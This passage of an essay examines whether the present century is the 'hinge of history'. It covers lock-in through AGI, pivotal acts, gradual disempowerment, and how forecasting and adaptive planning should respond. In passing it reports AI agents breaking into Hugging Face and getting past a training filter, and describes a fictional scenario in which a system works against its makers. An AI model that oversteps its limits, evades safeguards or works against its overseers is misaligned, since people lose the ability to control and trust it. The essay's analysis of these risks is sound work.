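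MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers about who holds a record. Suppose there will only ever be three people. The rule gives the first a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3, and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4. These chances add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1, because one of the three must be the most influential. Ord agreed that the rule was meant for one-off events and not for records in general. But he objected that MacAskill's prior led to too strong a conclusion. Even without evidence about particular weapons or diseases, it seemed to show that extinction or lock-in in the next century was almost impossible.

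Both priors do badly when tested against the past. Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible rate per century as equally likely, which gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a lock-in or extinction. Anyone using it from the start should have expected one long ago. Ord's variant does better, at about 1 in 79. A uniform prior has the opposite problem, because it makes early events too unlikely. Someone who thought the first Moon landing equally likely in any century of the next billion years would have given the first 2,000 centuries a 0.02% chance of including it.

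The first occurrence of an event tends to come early, but a record can be set at any time, so which prior is reasonable depends on whether a one-off event decides the long-term future. That is much of what the two sides disagree about, so the prior can't settle the question, and neither one in 100 million nor one in 20 deserves much confidence.

### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objected that MacAskill was addressing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit called our time the hinge of history because humanity's survival was in doubt, but MacAskill's version includes the assumption that humanity will survive and settle the galaxy. Anyone who knew MacAskill's version was true would therefore have no reason to worry about extinction.

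If we assume only that the *expected* number of future people is enormous, the prior comes out very differently. Let $N$ be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. For any given $N$, the chance of being in the top million is $1/N$, so the overall probability is the average of $1/N$. This can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of $N$. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone contributes

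$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{7{,}700} = \frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

which is 13 orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion.

One in 77,000 is still small, mainly because a million people are a tiny fraction of those now alive. The same 10% gives a prior of at least 10% that the present generation is more influential than any later one, because if it is the last generation, no later one can be more influential.

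Mogensen also questioned the argument from growing influence, because MacAskill never draws a clear line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts the time people use to recruit more altruists as investment, but apparently treats an attempt to shape a society's values through its religious institutions as spending. A natural definition of investment is any use of resources for distant benefits, but then everything people do for the long-term future is an investment.

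Even if spending can achieve more over time, that is also no reason to save unless saving achieves more than spending. If both had improved but had always done equal good, the trend would favour neither. Mogensen's criticisms don't settle whether we live at the hinge of history, but they greatly weaken MacAskill's case that we almost certainly don't.

### Do the effects wash out?

Even in an influential century, a decision matters to the distant future only if its effects last. Many people who care about that future believe that nearly all effects eventually fade, with extinction as the one exception. MacAskill responded to this view in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought.

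He first argued that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thought it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he put the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both figures are 50%, the chance that nobody would replace us is 25%. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

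An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own, so a takeover would not leave the universe empty either. People who think this would be a disaster are judging how good that civilisation would be. MacAskill saw no strong reason to allow that judgement but rule out judgements about different human futures.

To answer the objection, he needed effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a substantial part of civilisation's existence, and that change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction. The child conceived a minute later meets the first two conditions but not the third. The QWERTY keyboard has lasted since the 1870s, but as far as anyone can tell, it hasn't made the world much worse.

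A lock-in can meet all three. MacAskill takes his definition from *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is *locked in* at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature can keep changing. If either the United States or China might come to dominate the world, the moment that settles which one does could be a lock-in, even if the winner's government goes on changing for centuries. MacAskill notes that the definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is notable or how large the reduction must be, so lock-in is just a strong form of path dependence.

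### Why the future might settle down

Almost nothing in history has lasted on this scale, but Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then stays in one slot. MacAskill lists seven developments, each of which could remove something that has kept societies changing. He assumes that people will probably develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, and that technology will then advance very quickly.

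| Development | What it would remove |
|---|---|
| Institutions run by AGI | Successors who abandon or reinterpret the founders' aims |
| Very long or endless lives | The deaths of rulers |
| Design of new minds | Generations that reject their parents' values |
| Precise control over one's own beliefs and wishes | Changes of mind |
| Technology that has nothing left to discover | Disruptive inventions |
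| Worldwide concentration of power | Rivals |
| Weapons that favour defence | Conquest |

The first development would work roughly as follows. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI power over the police and the army, and over any attempt to build machines that would disobey.
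3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. When later versions have changed through experience, it reloads the original to check whether they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's machines would do. The result would be permanent but would depend on constant conditional interventions. As with the smallpox campaign, one decision would adopt the rule and many later actions would carry it out.

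Defence-dominance could instead preserve the initial division of resources. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it can keep it, so the rule for dividing up the stars could matter for as long as the stars last. A "finders keepers" rule would give the stars to whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would give them to whoever was richest.

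### From ten years to ten million

Leaders could make their power permanent in stages. Forethought imagines leaders who are secure for 10 years and use that time to secure 20 more, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The point of no return could therefore come well before the technology for permanent control exists.

How long such a regime lasts depends on its chance of failing in each period. Suppose this chance is always 10%. The first ten periods cover about 10,000 years, and the regime has a 35% chance of surviving them all. The first twenty cover about 10 million years, and its chance of surviving those is 12%. If every period lasted only 10 years, the regime would have almost no chance of lasting even a thousand years. To have a real chance of lasting forever, it also has to become safer from one period to the next. If the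 chance of failure starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never failing.

Each success at extending control therefore has to make the next one longer or easier, and MacAskill does not show how likely that is. He cites the crusade that destroyed the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and the purges of Stalin and Pol Pot. These are good evidence that rulers will want to try, but weaker evidence that they would succeed. Mary I of England burned Protestants to restore Catholicism, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. Pol Pot lost power within four years. MacAskill would reply, correctly, that these rulers lacked the technologies in his table, but then his case depends on the technologies rather than the history.

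### A third of the variance

Forethought reports MacAskill's overall estimate that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with a 50% chance of each. The variance is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Events that moved the chance of a good future to either 79% or 21% would reduce the variance by about a third, to 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.166. A one in three chance of settling the matter completely, and otherwise learning nothing, would reduce the variance by the same amount on average.

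MacAskill argues in detail that the mechanisms could work and that power-seeking people would use them. For the arrival of AGI, he relies on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which gave a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100. The figure of a third is his own judgement, with no calculation behind it. He offers some support for his view that dictatorship would make the future worse, arguing that the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be cruel and would rarely have to face opposing opinions. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, conceded in *weak point in most important century lock in*, on Cold Takes, that his own discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it.

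The estimate is also in tension with MacAskill's earlier scepticism. If this century removes a third of the variance, all later centuries together can remove only the other two thirds, so at most two of them can be as important as this one. His earlier argument gave a tiny prior to this kind of claim for a civilisation that may last millions of centuries. The two positions can still be consistent, because a century can settle a great deal even if people trying to influence it have few good opportunities.

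### One act or many

Some people who expect a decisive century have concluded that someone must take a decisive action during it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He expected the first project to build a sufficiently powerful AI to have only a short lead. Because computers and algorithms keep improving, he argued, smaller and smaller groups would become able to build an AI that could kill everyone. If the leading developers all held back, they would only delay the disaster.

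Yudkowsky concluded that while only one or a few projects had such an AI, somebody would have to use it for a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. He used it to show the scale of action he thought necessary, not as a recommendation. He also argued that nobody had found a pivotal act that an AI weak enough to be safe could perform.

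Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, criticised the idea of a pivotal act in two essays in 2022, one before Yudkowsky's list and one after it. In the first, he argued that planning such an act is dangerous in itself. If a company plans to disable its competitors' computers, those competitors and their governments have a reason to fear it, to hurry and perhaps to strike first. The company's staff may also stop trusting each other, because whoever controls the AI could impose their will on the world. These effects begin as soon as people learn of the plan, even if nobody carries it out.

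In the second, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepted that humanity may need to change course sharply, but denied that one agent has to make the whole change. One example is an immune system for the internet, in which computers become much more secure and a network of devices can shut down machines that appear to be running a rogue AI. Many companies and governments could build it in stages. Critch admitted that involving more people makes coordination harder, but he expected the necessary risks to be less extreme.

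Yudkowsky's argument about the time limit applies to this proposal too. A network that covers nine countries in ten does not stop a project in the tenth, and if the number of capable groups keeps growing, a slow negotiation may finish too late. Critch objects that planning a pivotal act may speed up the race the act is supposed to end. Their disagreement is therefore largely about speed, and neither had measured how fast capable groups multiply or how fast institutions can agree on rules. If the groups multiply faster, Critch's process fails, but if institutions can keep up, the pivotal act adds a large risk for little benefit.

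Both proposals involve conditional interventions. If someone burned every GPU once, factories could make more, so a lasting pivotal act would also have to stop people from replacing them. That means watching for new chips and acting when they appear. Shutting down a machine that seems to be running a rogue AI is also a conditional intervention. The two men disagree about whether one group should impose the rule or many should agree to it. Yudkowsky has since moved towards the second option. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs and to enforce it.

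### Danger without a decisive moment

Both sides of that dispute have in mind a disaster that would, in principle, happen at an identifiable time. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also permanently lose control of their future with no such moment, through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do things, without any AI seizing power.

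The argument starts from why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Votes and laws are part of the reason, but these institutions also need people to keep running. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, the institutions can go on without people and lose one of the main pressures to serve them. There is a rough precedent in some governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and care little about what their citizens want.

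Competition drives each step. A company that keeps its human managers after its rivals have replaced theirs with AI will lose business, and a country that slows down to protect its citizens may fall behind others. Losses in one area then spread to the rest. People whose work is no longer needed have less money to spend on influencing politics, and governments that need them less have less reason to protect their incomes. AI systems that write most of the news and entertainment can make the change seem normal.

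Suppose 100 such changes each reduce people's remaining influence by 2%. People would be left with 13% of the influence they started with. Cancelling any one change would leave them with 13.5%, so no single decision would have disempowered them, and blocking just one would have achieved little.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that people would gradually lose control if each AI reliably did what its owner wanted. He argued that people would still own the companies and machines and could live on the profits, and that their AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control. Kulveit and colleagues think such loyalty is not enough, because the pressure comes from competition between institutions. Even if an adviser correctly predicts that everyone will lose from a race, a chief executive still has to choose between racing and being the only one to lose.

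That reply is convincing for companies in a competitive market, but less so for voters, who can bind all the companies in a country at once while their votes still count. It also matters how much profit owners would lose to competitors if they spent some of their wealth on human welfare. Most could afford to lose 1%, but few could afford to lose half. The paper describes a mechanism and gives historical parallels, but it doesn't estimate that loss or how fast people would lose influence, so it makes a stronger case that the danger is possible than that it is likely.

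### Settings where no few decisions matter

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, called a setting *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a setting, only average behaviour over long periods matters, where "long" means much longer than it takes to notice a fault, collect new data and retrain the system.

Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a year, and none of them can lose more than a millionth of the year's value. If each fault takes 10,000 decisions to find and repair, five faults in a year lose at most 5% of the value, however bad the decisions made before the repairs. But if a single decision could destroy everything, repairing faults afterwards would not protect against that loss.

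Christiano used the low-stakes case to separate two problems in AI safety, without claiming that the real world is low-stakes. One problem is giving a system the right goal, which people can work on by correcting it repeatedly, and the other is making sure that it never fails disastrously.

The definition also shows why small decisions can be unsafe. It requires people to remain able to correct the system, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe gradually removes that ability. Each of the 100 changes could be trivial, and people could reverse them for a long time. The danger is that people might notice the problem only after losing the influence they needed to solve it. By then, reversing the changes might require many institutions to act together, even though none of them had ever made an important decision.

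### A decisive century without a decisive decision

If MacAskill's estimate is right, this century is one of the most important there will ever be. In the example of a good or bad future, it typically moves the chance of a good one by 29 percentage points. A single vote or order could do that, and so could a thousand independent decisions that each move the chance up or down by 0.9 points. Either way, the century accounts for a third of the variance, but each of the thousand decisions accounts for only a thousandth of that third. If a shared pressure such as competition pushes all thousand the same way, in a direction nobody could have predicted, each has to move the chance by only 0.03 points.

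## Where forecasting and planning effort should go

Someone who believes that this century matters unusually much still has to choose between studying one coming vote closely and keeping watch over a thousand ordinary decisions. Decision theory offers a common measure for the two. The *value of information* is how much a forecast is expected to improve the outcome by changing what somebody does:

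$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}(\text{outcome} \mid a, f)\right] - \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}(\text{outcome} \mid a)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $f$ is the forecast. The first term is the expected outcome if the agent sees the forecast before choosing, and the second is the expected outcome if the agent chooses without it.

An accurate forecast can fail to improve a decision. Suppose a minister is 80% sure that option A is better than option B, and consults a forecaster who is right 80% of the time. If the forecaster picks A, the minister chooses A as before. If the forecaster picks B, the minister should now think each option equally likely to be better, so switching gains nothing. The same forecast would be very useful to a minister who had no idea which option was better.

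*Improving judgments of existential risk* claims that even modest gains in forecasting only one to five years ahead would save an enormous number of lives in expectation. Under the formula, those gains save lives only if somebody acts on the forecasts.

### One large choice and a hundred small ones

Suppose an agency faces one large choice between two options. The right option is worth 100 units and the wrong one is worth nothing. The agency has no idea which is which, so it can expect 50 units. A forecast that costs 5 units and is right 80% of the time raises this to 80, before subtracting the cost of the forecast.

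The agency also makes a hundred small decisions, each worth 1 unit if correct. It gets 70% of them right by habit. A monitoring rule, such as inspecting a bridge whenever a sensor detects unusual movement, raises this to 85% and costs 3 units in total.

| | Gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, if the agency always recognises the large choice | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Monitoring rule | 15 | 3 | 12 |
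| Forecast, if it recognises the large choice one time in ten and pays only then | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, but it has to pay the forecasters throughout | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The forecast is twice as good as the monitoring rule if the agency always recognises the large choice when it arrives, and much worse if it usually doesn't. For the forecast to match the rule, the agency has to recognise the large choice 48% of the time, or 57% if it pays the forecasters throughout.

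False alarms raise the cost of forecasting. In the study of diplomatic cables, 13.5% of the classifier's alarms were correct. At that rate, the agency would buy about seven forecasts for every real choice, spending 37 units to gain 30.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has tried to find out in advance which events would tell people most about a distant outcome. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, chose the outcome that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them working on AI risk, and three *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in short-term prediction. The method has four steps:

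1. The interviewee estimates the probability of the final outcome.
2. The interviewee names an event, with at least a 10% chance of happening, that would change this estimate a lot. They then name a later event that would change it further, and so on, which gives one path through a tree of possibilities.
3. Question writers turn each event into a question with exact terms, so that nobody can dispute the answer later.
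4. Forecasters estimate how likely the event is, and how likely the final outcome would be if it happened.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list.

McCaslin and colleagues scored a question by what share of the uncertainty about the final outcome its answer would remove on average. Suppose a forecaster gives the outcome a 10% chance, and would raise this to 30% if a certain event happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. The event has a 20% chance of happening. If uncertainty is measured by entropy, as with the language models' tokens, learning whether the event happened removes about 14% of the uncertainty. For an event that would raise the estimate to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening, the figure is 5.5%.

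The superforecasters estimated that the most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response, the answer to which would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty. The next most informative, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems in some country would shut many people out of voting, travel, housing or their own bank accounts by 2030. The best of ten popular questions from public forecasting sites would remove only 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

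With so few forecasters, one who found a question very informative could raise its average substantially, and every question had at least one forecaster who learned little or nothing from it. Even the best question removed only 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. A separate group of 11 experts, who were much more worried about AI, expected to learn most from later events. Questions about 2050 to 2070 removed 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.6% for questions about 2030. People who wait for the most informative signs may therefore have little time left to act on them.

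The score measures changes of belief, so a high-scoring question can still have no value under the formula above. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the events to be causes of the outcome. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but adjusting the barometer won't prevent one. To turn such a tree into a plan, forecasters would also have to ask what a government would do differently after each answer. Another difficulty, raised in *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, is that people who disagree often see the world in different terms, so a shared list of questions may miss the source of their disagreement.

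### Scenarios that branch at one decision

A story that splits at a key moment can also direct attention to it. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows an imaginary American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. Late in 2027, evidence emerges that the newest system is working against its makers, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps going and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the committee slows down and people survive, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

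A story like this lets people rehearse a decision by asking who would sit on such a committee, what evidence it would see and whether anyone could overrule it. The objection is that a vivid decision point draws attention away from slow trends. By the time the committee meets, the company has a Chinese rival close behind and depends on a system that hardly anyone understands. Both problems built up over many months, and working on either might achieve more than working on the vote. If humans lose influence gradually, there might not be such a vote.

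Vivid detail also distorts judgements of probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

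One remedy is to compare actions across several scenarios. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, wrote four scenarios for 2030 and combined them with forecasts to look for the most useful policies. If an action helps in three of the four, its value does not depend on the result of one memorable vote.

### Muddling through

The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that governments could plan far ahead. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that officials cannot list every option, rank all their values or trace every consequence. He thought they do better to compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one and correct the results at the next step. Earlier steps of a similar size give them some idea of what to expect, and they can usually reverse a small mistake.

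Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that making policy in small steps works only if present policy is roughly satisfactory and if problems and the means of dealing with them change slowly. A government facing a new weapon has no earlier steps to learn from. Amitai Etzioni added in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967) that small steps need a direction, which comes from larger decisions. He suggested that planners survey the whole field roughly and examine a few parts closely, like a weather satellite with one wide-angle camera and one for detail.

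Lindblom argued in 1979 that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy faster than rare large ones. But this assumes that officials can keep making changes in the same direction. Congress did not do so with the federal minimum wage, which stayed the same for fifteen years.

### Signposts, triggers and prepared actions

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a method that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described in 2013, keeps the small steps but works out the later ones in advance:

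1. Planners find the conditions under which present arrangements would no longer be good enough, such as a sea level too high for a flood barrier.
2. They list the actions that could take over at that point, and the conditions under which each of those would fail in turn.
3. They choose *signposts*, which are things to measure, and *triggers*, the readings at which the next action should begin.
4. They prepare that action so that it is ready when the trigger comes.

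London's flood defences follow a plan of this kind, Thames Estuary 2100, which England's Environment Agency adopted in 2012. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and revises the plan as they change. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also intends to decide by 2040 how to replace or improve the barrier, and to finish the work by 2070.

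The longer a response takes, the more a conditional plan resembles a single early decision. Suppose a barrier can cope with another 60 cm of sea-level rise, the sea rises by 1 cm a year and a replacement takes 30 years to build. The plan then has to trigger construction when the sea has risen by 30 cm. If the sea starts rising by 2 cm a year just after that, the remaining 30 cm takes only 15 years and the new barrier comes 15 years late. Planners who want to be safe against the faster rate have to start building immediately.

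A trigger is also useless without an action attached to it. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that governments can use a threshold only if they specify what they would do if they knew it was about to be crossed, and would not do otherwise. Some coastal plans do this for ice-sheet collapse. For most other proposed climate thresholds, they found that the only actions suggested are faster emission cuts and untested emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

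### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition arises. Holden Karnofsky recommended such promises to AI developers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, a company could promise that if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company will not release it without strong safeguards. People can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about how soon a model will have this ability.

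The developers had a mixed record of keeping their promises in 2026. In February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got past an internet filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. A week later Reuters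 reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

OpenAI did stop, but after incidents that people could still contain. Anthropic's old pledge was meant to work before any harm occurred, when a pause is hardest to justify to investors because the company bears the cost immediately and a rival may not pause at all. Kennedy's plan for responding to attacks on U-2 aircraft had the same weakness, because he could decide not to keep his own promise. If outsiders think a company has a 50% chance of keeping a pledge, they should count on only half of the protection it offers.

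### Money kept for later

Planners who can't tell when a decisive moment will come can keep resources in reserve for it. The economist Philip Trammell defends *patient philanthropy*, which means investing money now to give away later, perhaps much later. Trammell (2020) says in *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history* that when to give depends on the expected return, the risk that the giver's values will change, and whether today's best opportunities will soon vanish.

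Suppose a decisive moment has a chance $h$ of arriving each year, and money then does $M$ times as much good as it does now. While the donor waits, the expected usefulness of the money shrinks by a fraction $d$ a year, because fraud, changes of management and rising costs more than offset the interest. The donor recognises the moment with probability $q$, and money that misses it does no good. Compared with giving now, the reserve is worth about

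$$M\,q\,\frac{h}{h+d}$$

If $h$ and $d$ are both 2% and $M$ is 10, the reserve does five times as much good as giving now if the donor is sure to recognise the decisive moment, but only half as much if the donor has a one in ten chance of recognising it. Recognition can be difficult even in an obvious emergency. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, Pablo (2020), in *Phil Trammell*, reported that Trammell doubted the pandemic was one of the moments for which patient donors should wait. Waiting is also a mistake if the decisive moment is now, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's argument accepts that living at the hinge of history would be a powerful reason to spend immediately.

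Trammell also has an argument for waiting that doesn't depend on a decisive moment. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two funders who support the same cause, one of whom cares less about the future than the other. If each were paying for something that benefited only them, and every doubling of spending added the same benefit, each would do best to spend a yearly share of their money equal to the rate at which they discount the future. The impatient funder might spend 5% a year and the patient one 0.5%. When they fund a shared cause, the patient funder can see that the impatient one is already paying for the early years. In the simplest cases, the patient funder therefore spends nothing until the other has finished spending. A small patient funder would then lose almost as much from a law requiring yearly payments as from having the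 whole fund confiscated.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objected that the recipients could invest the money themselves. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people now and they invest it at 7% a year, they will have $8.68 trillion in a century, the same amount the donor's fund would have had, and they could have spent some of it earlier if they needed to. This is a good objection to a fund that plans to hand out cash. It is weaker against a reserve for emergencies such as pandemics, because people who each hold a small part of the money can't easily combine it to pay for a vaccine.

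### General readiness

A reserve can also be a trained team, and versatility can matter more than skill. If five kinds of crisis are equally likely, a team that can respond to all of them, but only half as well as a specialist team, can expect to do two and a half times as much good as a team trained for just one.

Vaccine research before 2020, for example, was useful without anyone having to predict which coronavirus would cause the next pandemic, or when. Scientists had worked for years on how to stabilise a protein found on other coronaviruses. When Chinese researchers published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, the American company Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine within days.

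### Sensitive intervention points

Climate researchers have proposed looking for places where a small push would have large effects. *Sensitive intervention points in the post-carbon transition* (Farmer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of push. A *kick* moves a system onto a new course without changing its rules, and a *shift* changes the rules.

Their main example of a kick is subsidising solar power. Since 1990 the cost of solar panels had fallen by 10% a year while installations grew by 26% a year. At those rates, installations double every three years and the cost falls by 27% with each doubling. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, which makes panels cheaper still, so a subsidy can start a process that later continues without it. But this kick was hardly a single decision, since several governments paid for it over decades.

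Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 shows how one vote can set up a long series of corrections. A small group drafted it when all the main parties agreed on the issue. The Act required an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050, and created an expert committee to propose a limit on emissions for every five-year period and report on progress. Farmer and colleagues note that British emissions fell dramatically over the next decade, but a tax on carbon from power stations and cheaper alternatives to coal also contributed. Later politicians can also undo such a decision. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election.

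Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had used the theory of complex systems to find any of their four examples. The examples show that sensitive points exist, but they are weak evidence that planners could find the next one in advance.

Kopp and colleagues are more sceptical of tipping points in general. They argue that social changes which look abrupt usually have causes going back decades, so crediting the final push overlooks most of them. They also doubt that physical thresholds are known precisely enough to guide policy. One review placed the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation between 1.4 °C and 8.0 °C of warming. In some climate models, the circulation sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under identical emissions.

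If every value in that range is equally likely, each tenth of a degree of warming adds about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of collapse. Planners therefore have the same reason to act on a sharp threshold at an unknown temperature as on a gradually rising danger, and every small cut in emissions helps. But this criticism applies mainly to thresholds that people want to avoid. For beneficial changes, Kopp and colleagues suggest "leverage points" may be a better term, and that idea is close to what Farmer and colleagues had in mind.

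### When to commit and when to test first

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of gaining 10 units and a 40% chance of losing 10. Committing at once gains 2 units on average. Running a small trial first, which uses up 1 unit and reveals whether the project will work, raises the average gain to 5 units, because the planner goes ahead only if the result is good. The table shows how much each condition has to change, with the others held fixed, before committing at once becomes the better choice.

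| Condition | Committing at once is better if |
|---|---|
| Reversibility | Undoing a failed project limits the loss to less than 2.5 |
| Delay | Waiting for the trial reduces the possible gain to less than 5 |
| Recognisability | The trial gives the right answer less than 70% of the time |
| Cost of waiting | The trial costs more than 4 |

If a project is easy to undo, the planner can start it in full and correct it along the way, with little need for a forecast. Forecasts that take a lot of effort make the most sense for irreversible choices that people can see coming, with enough time to use the forecast. When people can't see such a choice coming, standing rules and general readiness are better, as long as they take little effort to maintain for years.

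These conditions can also conflict. A new flood barrier is nearly impossible to undo, which favours waiting for better data, but it takes decades to build, which favours starting early. Planners can partly resolve this by reserving the land and commissioning the designs now, at a small fraction of the cost, and putting off the decision to build until the sea level reaches the trigger.
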